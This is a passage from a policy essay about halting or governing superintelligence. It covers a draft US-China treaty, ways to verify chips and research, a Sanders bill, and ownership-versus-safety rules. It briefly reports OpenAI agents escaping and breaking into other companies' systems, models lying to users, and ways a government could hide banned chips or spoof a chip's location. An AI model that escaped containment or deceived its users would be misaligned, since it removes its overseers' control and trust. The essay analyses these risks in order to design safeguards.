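The United States and China would at first be the only members of an Executive Council, which could admit others later. The council would decide by consensus, so each member would have a veto. The technical body would count chips, review training runs and update the limits. In an emergency its director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

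Access to chips is the main reward for joining. Members would normally refuse to sell non-members AI chips or the machines that make them, though non-members might still rent monitored chips in member countries. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and Scher and colleagues suggest it could accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

Enforcement would go through several steps:

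1. A member raises a concern, and the accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain.
2. The council can order a challenge inspection. The country must admit the inspectors within 24 hours, but need not accept more than 20 such inspections a year.
3. If the council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, require the country to give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions.
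4. As a last resort, any member can take "protective actions", such as hacking a project, seizing its chips or bombing its data centre.

The last step, an attack, can also target non-members and does not need the council's approval in advance. The attacking country must explain publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop. It may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the attack afterwards.

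The consensus rule seriously weakens the middle steps, because either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites or a finding that it had broken the treaty. Each would do its own intelligence gathering and receive everything the technical body learned, so it might well discover that the other was cheating. But it would then have to rely on its own sanctions, sabotage or force.

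A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and other members could still attack its AI projects. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such conditions are hard to enforce, since North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and developed weapons despite sanctions. As a further safeguard, they mention letting the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chip clusters, which would be a harsher version of Bostrom's shared switch.

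### How the halt would start and end

Scher and colleagues sketch one possible route in six stages. In the first, the United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and they begin tracking chips. In the second, they set up secure lines of communication, exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems, and notify each other before large training runs. In the third, they negotiate limits and test ways to verify them. The treaty takes effect in the fourth. In the fifth, researchers and governments work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, and in the sixth they build it safely.

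The US–China hotline that the White House announced in September 2026 would fit the second stage. None of the first three stages would forbid a large training run, so the speed of negotiations is important. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons followed nine years of intermittent talks. If an AI treaty took as long and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the computation needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of nearly 20,000 before the halt began.

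The conditions for ending the halt are less precise than those for imposing it. They might include:

- a field of alignment research that has solved problems successfully for years;
- an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models;
- an AI development project under global monitoring.

Governments might also want to deal with unemployment and concentrations of power first. The articles contain no test for ending the halt. They give the treaty unlimited duration, with a review conference every three years, and any amendment needs the consent of both the United States and China. Either country could therefore keep the halt in force by withholding consent, which makes Bostrom's fear that a temporary pause might become permanent reasonable here.

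### Counting and locating chips

Verification starts with chips because advanced AI needs thousands of them and few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes a type of machine critical for producing them. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre.

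Existing chips are harder to find. Governments could require owners to report them and then check the reports against sales records, satellite images, electricity use and interviews with technicians. Satellites can usually spot a site with more than 10,000 H100s, but 16 of them use only about 11 kilowatts. Scher and colleagues would therefore start with the largest clusters:

| H100s in the cluster | Time needed to reach 10^24 FLOP | Target for registering the cluster |
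|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

For every size except the largest, the target falls at about the time a hidden cluster could finish a banned run. But the schedule conflicts with the treaty's text, which gives countries 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit.

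Once inspectors have found the chips, they have to make sure that nobody moves them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two methods. Inspectors could immediately start counting the chips in person and installing cameras. Alternatively, chips could prove their location by answering messages from servers around the world. A quick answer shows that the chip is near the server, because no signal can travel faster than light. The chip would sign its answers with a secret key, and a government that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

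The main weakness Scher and colleagues admit is that a government could deliberately undermine the chip count in its own country. They estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China. Even 1% of the lower figure would be 1,000 chips, enough to exceed the training limit in 12 days.

### Checking what a data centre is running

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they must distinguish banned training from permitted uses, such as running an existing model for customers. In one approach, similar to financial auditing, the owner keeps a register of everything the chips do, and inspectors verify enough of it to show that the unverified time would be too short for a banned training run.

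At the speed used above, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 281,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 1,000 H100s has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for at least 61% of them to rule out a hidden run of this size. The largest data centres are the easiest to find, but their records would have to be the most complete. With 100,000 H100s, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.6% of the chip-hours.

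Inspectors could check entries by rerunning some of the work and comparing the results. But the work may contain secrets, so both sides would need to trust the computers used for the check. Scher and Thiergart think this would be hard to achieve.

Another method is to restrict the connections between chips. Chips must exchange large amounts of data during training, but much less when a finished model answers questions. Inspectors might allow fast connections within a group of 128 chips but only slow ones to other groups, so that the data centre could still serve customers but could not easily combine its chips for a large training run. Training methods that need less communication would weaken this safeguard, which is one reason the treaty restricts research on them.

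Scher and Thiergart admit that most of their methods need years of research and development before they can be used, but they think physical access can often compensate for immature technology. The treaty provides for continuous on-site monitoring and requires owners to switch chips off if inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing. This fallback is workable, but it could make the treaty much more expensive for companies that depend on those chips.

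Checking what a finished model is doing is harder still, because an AI that answers customers' questions and one that designs better training algorithms may use the same chips in much the same way. In 2025 Scher and colleagues did not think existing models could speed up the development of superintelligence much. That became doubtful by September 2026, when Amodei wrote that AI was considerably speeding up its own development. A treaty signed now would need to provide for monitoring how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones.

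### Finding banned research

Research is the hardest activity to monitor because it may require little more than a few people and a few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible measures. Eight are for finding secret projects, 12 for monitoring known organisations such as OpenAI, five for checking how declared chips are used, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading.

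Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most useful tools against secret projects. An American programme for reporting financial crime could serve as a model. It pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, which is a manageable number to watch.

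An AI system could read all the code of known organisations and report only signs of banned work to inspectors, which would protect other secrets. Similar systems could monitor what people ask existing models to do. Inspectors could also look for new algorithms in any training run on declared chips. A secret project that invented a better method might then be unable to use it in the world's largest data centres.

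Small experiments could still produce a lot of algorithmic progress. About half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work that used less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. That is below the treaty's 16-chip limit, so researchers could run the same experiments on unmonitored chips. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and researchers would need bigger clusters to find out which. Prison sentences and social stigma would also deter many people. Scher guesses that the total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

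The biggest weakness Scher identifies is secret data centres. They become more dangerous as AI takes over research, because a secret project would then need chips but few human experts. Having fewer employees would also make whistleblowing, the most promising way of catching such projects, less effective.

### The Sanders bill and the campaign for prohibition

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, which they unveiled on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, presents the bill as a way to hold Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to their promises to stop or pause development if their safeguards proved inadequate.

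The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, as summarised by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence unusually broadly. The definition covers AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, as well as AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching people is enough for AGI, so the bill would apparently ban AGI too. The new department would have to decide whether AGI already exists before it could tell which models were illegal.

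Roll Call reported that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving people, modifying their own functions or helping to design weapons of mass destruction. The ban might cover many current models. Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that models already lied to users despite developers' efforts to prevent it.

The bill and the draft treaty differ in several ways:

| | Draft treaty | Sanders bill |
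|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Worldwide, as far as members can enforce it | United States |
| What it restricts | Large training runs, chip clusters and some research | AI with certain abilities, and advanced AI until rules exist |
| How long it lasts | Until development is safe | Permanently for superintelligence |
| Who enforces it | Member states, led by the United States and China | A new federal department |
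| Penalties | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force | Up to 20 years in prison, or a "corporate death penalty" |

Banning abilities targets the danger more directly than limiting computation, but inspectors can measure computation before training starts, whereas some abilities become apparent only after a model exists. The bill would have the new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but by then it might be too late. The pause and the review of development plans would therefore do more than the ban to prevent the danger.

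The bill also lacks the treaty's international reach. It would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban through agreements and export controls, but the domestic pause would take effect whether or not other countries joined. Scher and colleagues estimated that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the risk seriously but wanted a more measured approach. President Trump would be an obstacle even with a friendlier Congress, since he told the United Nations that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Still,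 the bill is further along than the draft treaty, because members of a legislature have proposed it.

*A Narrow Path* (2024) argues that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, so governments should prevent its development for 20 years. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, wrote it with three co-authors. They would also ban some of the abilities that lead to superintelligence, including an AI's ability to break out of its computing environment and the use of AI to improve other AI at machine speed. Their plan combines limits on computation, as in the treaty, with bans on abilities, as in the Sanders bill. It also directly addresses rogue AI, since a developer would have to show that its system could not escape.

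### Objections and replies

Scher and colleagues discuss most of the common objections to a halt, including that governments could wait and pause when AI becomes more dangerous, which is close to the late pause that Bostrom favours. They reply that nobody can reliably tell when a system is about to become dangerous. Once somebody has trained such a system, governments would have to control every use of it as well as further training. Chips would also have spread to more places by then, and countries might have built secret data centres. This reply is strong if a trained system is hard to contain, as OpenAI's July incident suggests, but weaker if researchers need a working AGI to make progress on safety, because they could not build one during the halt.

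A secret project could also defeat the treaty by continuing after law-abiding countries had stopped. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might one day have to choose between the risk that a secret project succeeds and the risk of abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves. But they argue that inspections, intelligence and whistleblowers together would probably expose a large project. That is plausible while building superintelligence takes thousands of chips, but less so if better algorithms reduce the number to a few hundred.

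The treaty would give governments considerable power over their citizens. Governments would track chips, interview researchers and possibly install monitoring software on the researchers' computers. Scher warns that without safeguards such measures could help governments carry out political repression. Scher and colleagues argue that the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarianism, since an aligned superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. They also propose to limit the new powers narrowly and share control of them between countries. But Barnett and Scher earlier rated a halt as much safer than lightly regulated development for the risk of losing control of AI, and no safer for the risk of a permanent dictatorship.

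The treaty's protective actions create a risk of war. Members would presume that any unauthorised development above the limits aims at superintelligence, so a non-member that trained a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 might be attacked for something that was routine in 2025. The treaty requires any attack to be necessary and proportionate, and Scher and colleagues think that stating the threat openly would deter violations and make attacks less likely. They cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and striking a data centre in a country that has them would be much more dangerous. A non-member would also not have promised to refrain from retaliating.

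The most immediate obstacle is that the great powers do not want a halt. The United States would give up its lead, and Trump describes AI as a winner-take-all race. Scher and colleagues believe leaders would act if they understood the danger, because even a 10% chance of extinction would be intolerable. This assumes that leaders would accept such estimates, though experts disagree about them. A crisis might persuade leaders more quickly than an argument, and it would then be useful to have a treaty already drafted. For now, a more modest agreement may have the best prospects. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, Representative Ro Khanna called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

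### Who could build AGI after a halt

The draft treaty leaves out most of what is in OGI, which critics fault for not addressing rogue AI, misuse and development pauses. The treaty would leave ownership largely unchanged. Companies would keep their chips and could use them for permitted work, even if governments moved the smaller clusters into monitored facilities.

The treaty provides even less guidance for the period after the halt. A project under global monitoring might then develop AI. Scher and colleagues do not specify whether it would belong to AGI Corp, a national government or an international body like MacAskill's, whether there could be more than one such project, or who would receive the profits.

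Under the treaty, the United States and China must both agree to relax the limits, so they would decide together when development could resume, and they could make their consent depend on who did the work. Other members could send recommendations, but the council would be free to reject them. Brazil, for example, would be protected from other countries' superintelligence but would have no vote on when the halt ended or who benefited, whereas a Brazilian investor could at least buy shares in AGI Corp.

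This gap could make the treaty harder to agree on. China would want assurance that American companies, with more chips and experienced engineers, could not resume the race with a lead, and the United States would want assurance that China was not using the halt to catch up. The council could limit chip production, which would stop either country from building a large stockpile, but that would not settle who owned the first AGI.

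*A Narrow Path* goes somewhat further and proposes later phases in which international institutions would oversee the development of advanced AI. The Sanders bill would make the ban permanent, so nobody in the United States could lawfully build superintelligence unless Congress changed the law.

In June 2026 Sanders proposed a separate bill on ownership, which would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the largest AI companies. According to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026), he estimated that the resulting public fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. Together, the two bills would cover ownership and operating rules, but in almost the opposite way to OGI, because the government would take a 50% stake in the companies that Bostrom wants to protect from expropriation and forbid them to build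 the technology that he expects to make them so valuable.

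## Whether the missing measures can be added later or handled separately

Supporters of a halt would postpone decisions about ownership, and Bostrom most safety rules. According to Algon, extending OGI is part of Bostrom's plan. Bostrom writes that an international framework for safe AI might emerge gradually around OGI. A treaty could then strengthen the company's legal position and add rules on how it deploys AI.

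This reply works only if three things are true:

1. Ownership rules and safety rules are independent, so adopting one kind does not obstruct the other.
2. Governments will have time to write the safety rules after they have settled ownership.
3. Settling ownership first does not weaken support for safety rules.

Nuclear power offers some support for handling the missing measures separately, but not for adding them later. A reactor's owners and its safety regulator have separate roles, but the 1954 law that first let American companies own reactors also required them to get a licence.

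### Investor protections and emergency stops

Most of the time, ownership and safety rules would not interfere with each other. They conflict in an emergency, because some measures that make a company hard to seize also make it hard to switch off.

Spreading out AGI Corp's data centres to protect them from seizure would also make it harder to stop them all at once. Suppose an AI has spread through the company's own data centres, six in the United States and four in three other countries. American officials could cut the power to the six, but they would depend on the company's staff, who might have lost control of the machines, or on three foreign governments to stop the other four. If each government had a 90% chance of acting within an hour (an invented figure) and they decided independently, the chance that all three acted in time would be 73%.

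Foreign-held keys are less of an obstacle, since they let other countries stop the data centres but do not prevent the host government from cutting the power. However, the switch would protect investors only if the equipment resisted tampering by people in the building, and the same protections might delay technicians in an emergency. If countries withheld their messages during a contract dispute, they might also shut down the systems the company was using to monitor its models.

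Bostrom adds that shareholders may need extra safeguards if the government becomes deeply involved in the company. The government would probably become most involved when AI looked most dangerous, so these safeguards might be strongest when officials most needed to act quickly.

Careful drafting could remove much of this conflict. Expropriation transfers shares, profits or model weights to the state, whereas a safety stop leaves them with the company and temporarily prevents anyone from using the AI. A pledge could forbid the transfer and expressly allow the stop. Countries with data centres could also agree to honour one another's stop orders for, say, 72 hours, after which each would decide for itself. But these exceptions would be much easier to include in the original pledges than to add after investors had bought shares because of a broader promise.

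### Whether a halt would entitle shareholders to compensation

Bostrom counts on the compensation that the Fifth Amendment guarantees owners when the government takes their property. Courts can treat a severe enough regulation as a "taking". If a long halt counted as one, the government could still order it but might owe the companies an enormous sum.

One close precedent is the War Production Board's order of October 1942, which required most American gold mines to close so that miners would move to metals the war effort needed more. The order lasted nearly three years. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government owed the owners nothing, because it had not taken possession of the mines.

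In peacetime a court would probably weigh how much the owners lose, what they could reasonably have expected when they invested, and what kind of rule is involved. The Supreme Court favoured this approach in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), which concerned a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe while planners wrote new rules. The Court refused to treat the ban as an automatic taking, though it suggested that bans longer than a year might deserve special scepticism.

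A general halt on training new models would do fairly well by these standards. Companies could keep selling their existing models, so they would not lose everything. Investors in Anthropic also had some warning, since the company told them that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The government's case would be weaker in OGI-1, where the order would fall on one company, as judges are more suspicious of rules that single out one owner. Seizing the company's chips would be riskier still, because the Court held in *Horne* (2015) that the government had to pay raisin growers when it took part of their crop.

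Government promises can make compensation more likely. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker gave its trade secrets to a federal agency. The Supreme Court held that disclosing them could be a taking if the company submitted them while the law guaranteed confidentiality, but not if it submitted them after Congress changed the law to permit disclosure. Bostrom's pledges would resemble that guarantee because they are meant to make investors expect the government to leave the company alone, and a court would take that expectation into account.

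Germany had to compensate companies after a similar change of policy. In 2010 it extended the working lives of its nuclear power stations, and in 2011, after the Fukushima accident, it reversed the extension. In 2021 it agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion.

An AI halt could cost far more. Anthropic was briefly worth over $2 trillion on its first day of trading, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That is more than a quarter of annual US federal spending. Compensation would cover only the value the halt destroyed, but even a modest fraction of $2 trillion might make officials hesitate.

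Compensation can also arrive very late. Bostrom recounts that the United States seized the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1876–77, but the Sioux won $100 million in compensation only in 1980. They refused it because they wanted the land back. Such delays make an emergency stop easier, since the government can act first and argue about payment later, but they also make property rights less reassuring to investors.

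The United States already has wording that could exempt safety stops in advance. Under its 2012 model investment treaty, non-discriminatory rules that protect public health, safety or the environment do not count as indirect expropriation, except in rare circumstances. An OGI scheme could put a similar sentence into every pledge, law and share prospectus. To stop officials from using the exemption as cover for a seizure, it could apply only if:

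- the order covers every developer with a comparable system;
- officials publish their reasons within a few days, or give them to a court if publication would help attackers;
- the order expires after a fixed time unless officials produce new evidence;
- no shares, weights or profits pass to the government.

The June export controls on Anthropic's models would have failed the first two tests because they came in a private letter to one company. Investors would be right to worry about a looser exemption.

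### How long safety rules take

Bostrom himself says that ordinary rule-making would fall behind in a "fast takeoff", a rapid improvement from roughly human ability to superintelligence. This is the best reason to doubt that governments can add the rules later. He prefers to move forward "one tentative step at a time", with officials in close contact with the company. That is sensible when an error leaves time to correct it. But however close the contact, officials still need legal authority to overrule the company's managers, and somebody has to grant it beforehand.

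Events in 2026 give some idea of how quickly missing measures could be added. On 2 June President Trump signed an order letting the government examine advanced models for up to a month before release, if developers agreed. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a similar policy because he feared it would weaken America's technological lead (Newsday, 2026). In September a coalition was still asking the White House to publish its AI framework so that Congress could use it to write binding rules (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

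The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

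One aim of the controls is to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. OpenAI's agents did that in July. If the companies keep to the schedule, they will all have minimum standards about six months after OpenAI disclosed the break-ins.

Binding laws have taken longer. In February 2024 a California senator introduced a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. The governor vetoed it that September. California later passed a narrower law, Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026. It omits the shutdown requirement, the provision most relevant to rogue AI.

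The European Union proposed its AI Act in April 2021 and planned to apply most duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, which matter more for AGI, began to apply in August 2025.

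| Measure | First step | In effect or due | Time taken | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls on Fable 5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | Hours | Yes, but with no published standard |
| Auditors under the Accord | September 2026 | December 2026 | 3 months | No |
| Minimum standards under the Accord | September 2026 | January 2027 | 4 months | No |
| California's frontier AI law | February 2024 | January 2026 | 23 months | Yes |
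| First EU high-risk duties | April 2021 | December 2027 | 6 years 8 months | Yes |

The quick measures were either voluntary or used powers officials already had. Written, binding standards took years. If AI doubled the speed of its own development, a law that took 23 months would arrive after nearly four years' worth of progress at the old rate.

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to make the Accord binding. Doing so might be faster than starting again. Legislators can also act quickly after a shock, as Congress did when it passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But a law written that quickly may be a poor one, and an escaped AI might have to be stopped sooner. It would be safer for legislators to grant in advance the power to stop an AI system, and to let a regulator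 update the technical tests as the systems change.

### Rewards for people who raised the risk

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who comments on LessWrong, objects that OGI would reward the wrong people. He declined an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was valued at $1 billion because he did not want to add to the risk of human extinction. He thinks the founders and early investors of AGI companies have made that risk worse, and that OGI would legitimise giving them huge profits or extra influence over the future. He considers this unfair and also objects to the incentive it creates.

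Bostrom replied that financial rewards in the present economy have little to do with whether someone reduces existential risk. He sees a presumption against confiscating money that people invested under the existing rules. He suggests that moral praise or blame may be a better response to what they did, and would also accept somewhat higher taxes.

This is a reasonable defence of people who have already invested, but it doesn't address the incentive for new investors. A tax or safety charge announced today would not be retroactive for someone who buys shares tomorrow. Bostrom's illustrative tax on incomes above $1 trillion would also change little, because even at Anthropic's first-day peak, a shareholder would have needed to own about half the company to gain that much.

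A commenter on the paper suggested a more direct remedy, based on the economist Robin Hanson's idea of "foom liability" ("foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff). Developers would owe damages when their AI came close to causing a catastrophe, and might have to carry insurance because the damages could exceed what they could pay. The rule would cover near misses because nobody could collect damages after human extinction. It would make risk expensive for investors under any form of ownership, but it would work best if companies knew about it before they built dangerous systems.

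Anthropic's stock market listing shows how large the rewards have become. The company's value peaked that day at about 2,000 times the $1 billion at which Wei Dai could have invested, although an early stake would have grown less because the company issued more shares. The listing also gave Anthropic roughly $79 billion before fees to build AI, since the company itself sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares in the main offering, according to Anthropic (2026). Another commenter proposed that governments buy only existing shares. This would spread ownership with less risk of speeding up development, because the money would go to the shares' previous owners instead of the company.

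### Whether shareholders would resist safety rules

Owners of AGI companies have an obvious reason to oppose rules that delay new products. Anthropic has also made future spending commitments that would be hard to meet during a long halt. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) puts these at about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's cash before its public offering at $131 billion and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion.

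With the proceeds of the offering, Anthropic would have about $210 billion, less than a quarter of its commitments. The remaining $685 billion equals about ten years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, before any other costs, so the company needs its revenue to grow quickly. Suppliers and lenders who depend on Anthropic's payments would also have reason to oppose a halt. Computing contracts could include a clause that suspends payments during a government safety stop, but suppliers would charge for taking on that risk.

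Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if that plan fails. A speed limit on self-improving AI would restrict what its shareholders have invested in. Anthropic also warned investors in the filing that its position on safety might bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

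Wide shareholding could reduce this resistance, because investors who own a bit of everything lose less from a rule on AI. Suppose there is a 20% risk of a catastrophe that would make all investments worthless, and a safety rule would cut the value of AI companies by 20%. Considering money alone:

| Investor | Wealth in AI companies | Risk must fall from 20% to below |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | 100% | 0% (can only break even) |
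| Fund that depends heavily on AI | 40% | 13% |
| Fund with few AI shares | 5% | 19% |

A fund with few AI shares should accept the rule even if it reduces the risk only slightly, whereas the founder would at best break even. The table overstates founders' opposition because they also care about staying alive, but the fund still has more reason than they do to accept the rule.

However, the most diversified owners may have the least influence. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors. That would be only about 1% of the company, and the founders keep 50.1% of the votes. OGI would help most if it gave votes to pension funds and other diversified investors, as Bostrom would ideally like.

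Listing may also build support for safety rules by making problems visible. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor interviewed in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), thinks a public company's need to answer investors' questions could be as powerful as the special mechanisms in Anthropic's structure. That is plausible for dangers the company already knows about, but disclosure rules cannot make it report dangers it has not discovered. OpenAI, for example, did not know for days that its agents had escaped in July.

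*Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that in September Altman ruled out listing the company in 2026. He said it had much to do on safety and alignment and on cooperation between industry and governments, and he thought that listing at that moment would be ill-advised given the safety concerns. A company can also have financial reasons for waiting, but Altman's explanation is hard to reconcile with the idea that wider ownership can simply come first.

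### The case for handling safety separately

Simpler agreements often pass sooner. In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections for a complete ban on nuclear tests. In 1963 they dropped underground tests from the proposal and reached agreement in less than two weeks. The three countries stopped testing in the atmosphere, but underground testing continued for decades, and a complete ban, opened for signature in 1996, has still not come into force.

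Suppose, using invented figures, that ownership rules have a 60% chance of passing and safety rules have an independent 50% chance. A combined package that passes only if both parts would have passed alone would have a 30% chance. If legislators voted on the parts separately, the chance of getting both would still be 30%, but the chance of getting at least one would be 80%. That 80% includes a 30% chance of getting ownership rules without safety rules, the outcome that worries OGI's critics.

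A package can work better than adding safety measures later if each side gives something up. Companies want protection from expropriation, and governments want the power to stop dangerous systems, so a government could offer that protection in exchange for that power. If it grants the protection first, it has less to offer later. Bostrom suggests reserving high-vote shares for citizens of countries that accept a responsible AI framework, and the host government could likewise make its pledges conditional on the company accepting safety rules.

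Some measures don't need such a bargain. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience is society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks and accidents. For example, a hospital that repairs its software and keeps offline copies of its records is safer from an AI attack, no matter who owns the AI.

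Kapoor and his co-authors also expect the speed of AI's effects to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. If they are right, governments have more time to add safety rules than they would in a fast takeoff. This argument is most convincing for effects that require many people to change how they work, such as office automation. But an AI-driven attack can hit a hospital that has not adopted AI, and OpenAI's agents took only days to break into other companies.

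Resilience is therefore a strong defense against many kinds of misuse and limited escapes, but a much weaker one against a superintelligence that could find new vulnerabilities faster than people fixed the old ones. Kapoor and his co-authors take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research but do not assume that this leads to superintelligence. Someone who does expect superintelligence would still want a power to stop development in addition to resilience.

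### Writing stop powers into the charter

A middle course is to put a few emergency rules into the company's charter when its ownership is settled, and leave the more detailed regulation for later. This fits OGI well, since Bostrom already wants AGI companies to strengthen their internal governance, and it does not depend on Congress. AGI Corp's charter could contain these provisions:

- **Trigger.** The stop applies if an AI reaches an outside computer without permission, or if the auditor finds that the barriers around it have failed.
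- **Authority.** A named safety officer or the outside auditor can each order the stop alone.
- **Scope.** The order covers training, testing and internal use of the affected model in every country.
- **Restart.** Work resumes only when an independent committee accepts a written explanation of what went wrong and how the staff fixed it.
- **Protection.** Nobody can delete these provisions without the consent of an independent trust, however many votes they hold.

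Both the trigger and the restart rule would have applied at OpenAI before its agents' break-ins in July. The charter would still depend on staff reporting what they saw, so it would need to require them to do so.

Anthropic's structure shows why such detail is useful. Ortutay reports that its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects three of the seven directors by itself. Other shareholders, including the founders, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, who also needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. Gadinis points out that the trust cannot make everyday decisions, and that if it disagrees with the directors, it has to remove them. Removing directors might correct a bad policy over several months, but it would be far too slow to stop an escaped AI.

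A specific rule would also be easier to enforce than a general mission. In a listed Delaware public benefit corporation, shareholders who together own $2 million of shares can sue over the directors' duty to balance profit against the public benefit, but directors have wide discretion over that balance. They would have much less room to argue if the charter required the company to stop after a particular event and they had carried on.

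The protection against deletion matters most where the founders control the votes. Under Delaware's default rules, amending a charter requires approval from both the board and a majority of the voting power, so founders with 50.1% of the votes could remove a stop provision if the board agreed. A special share whose only power was to veto changes to the emergency rules would prevent this. It would intrude on the company much less than a golden share that let the government block any release.

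A charter binds only one company, so it could not deliver a long pause while rivals kept working. If its triggers were too sensitive, staff might also learn to avoid reporting minor breaches. But a leading company would lose little of its lead by stopping for a few days, and it could adopt the rules without waiting for its competitors. Adopting them would be easiest before outside investors bought shares. Anthropic has already listed, though its founders have enough votes to approve an amendment if the board proposes one. OpenAI can still write these rules into its charter before it sells shares to the public.
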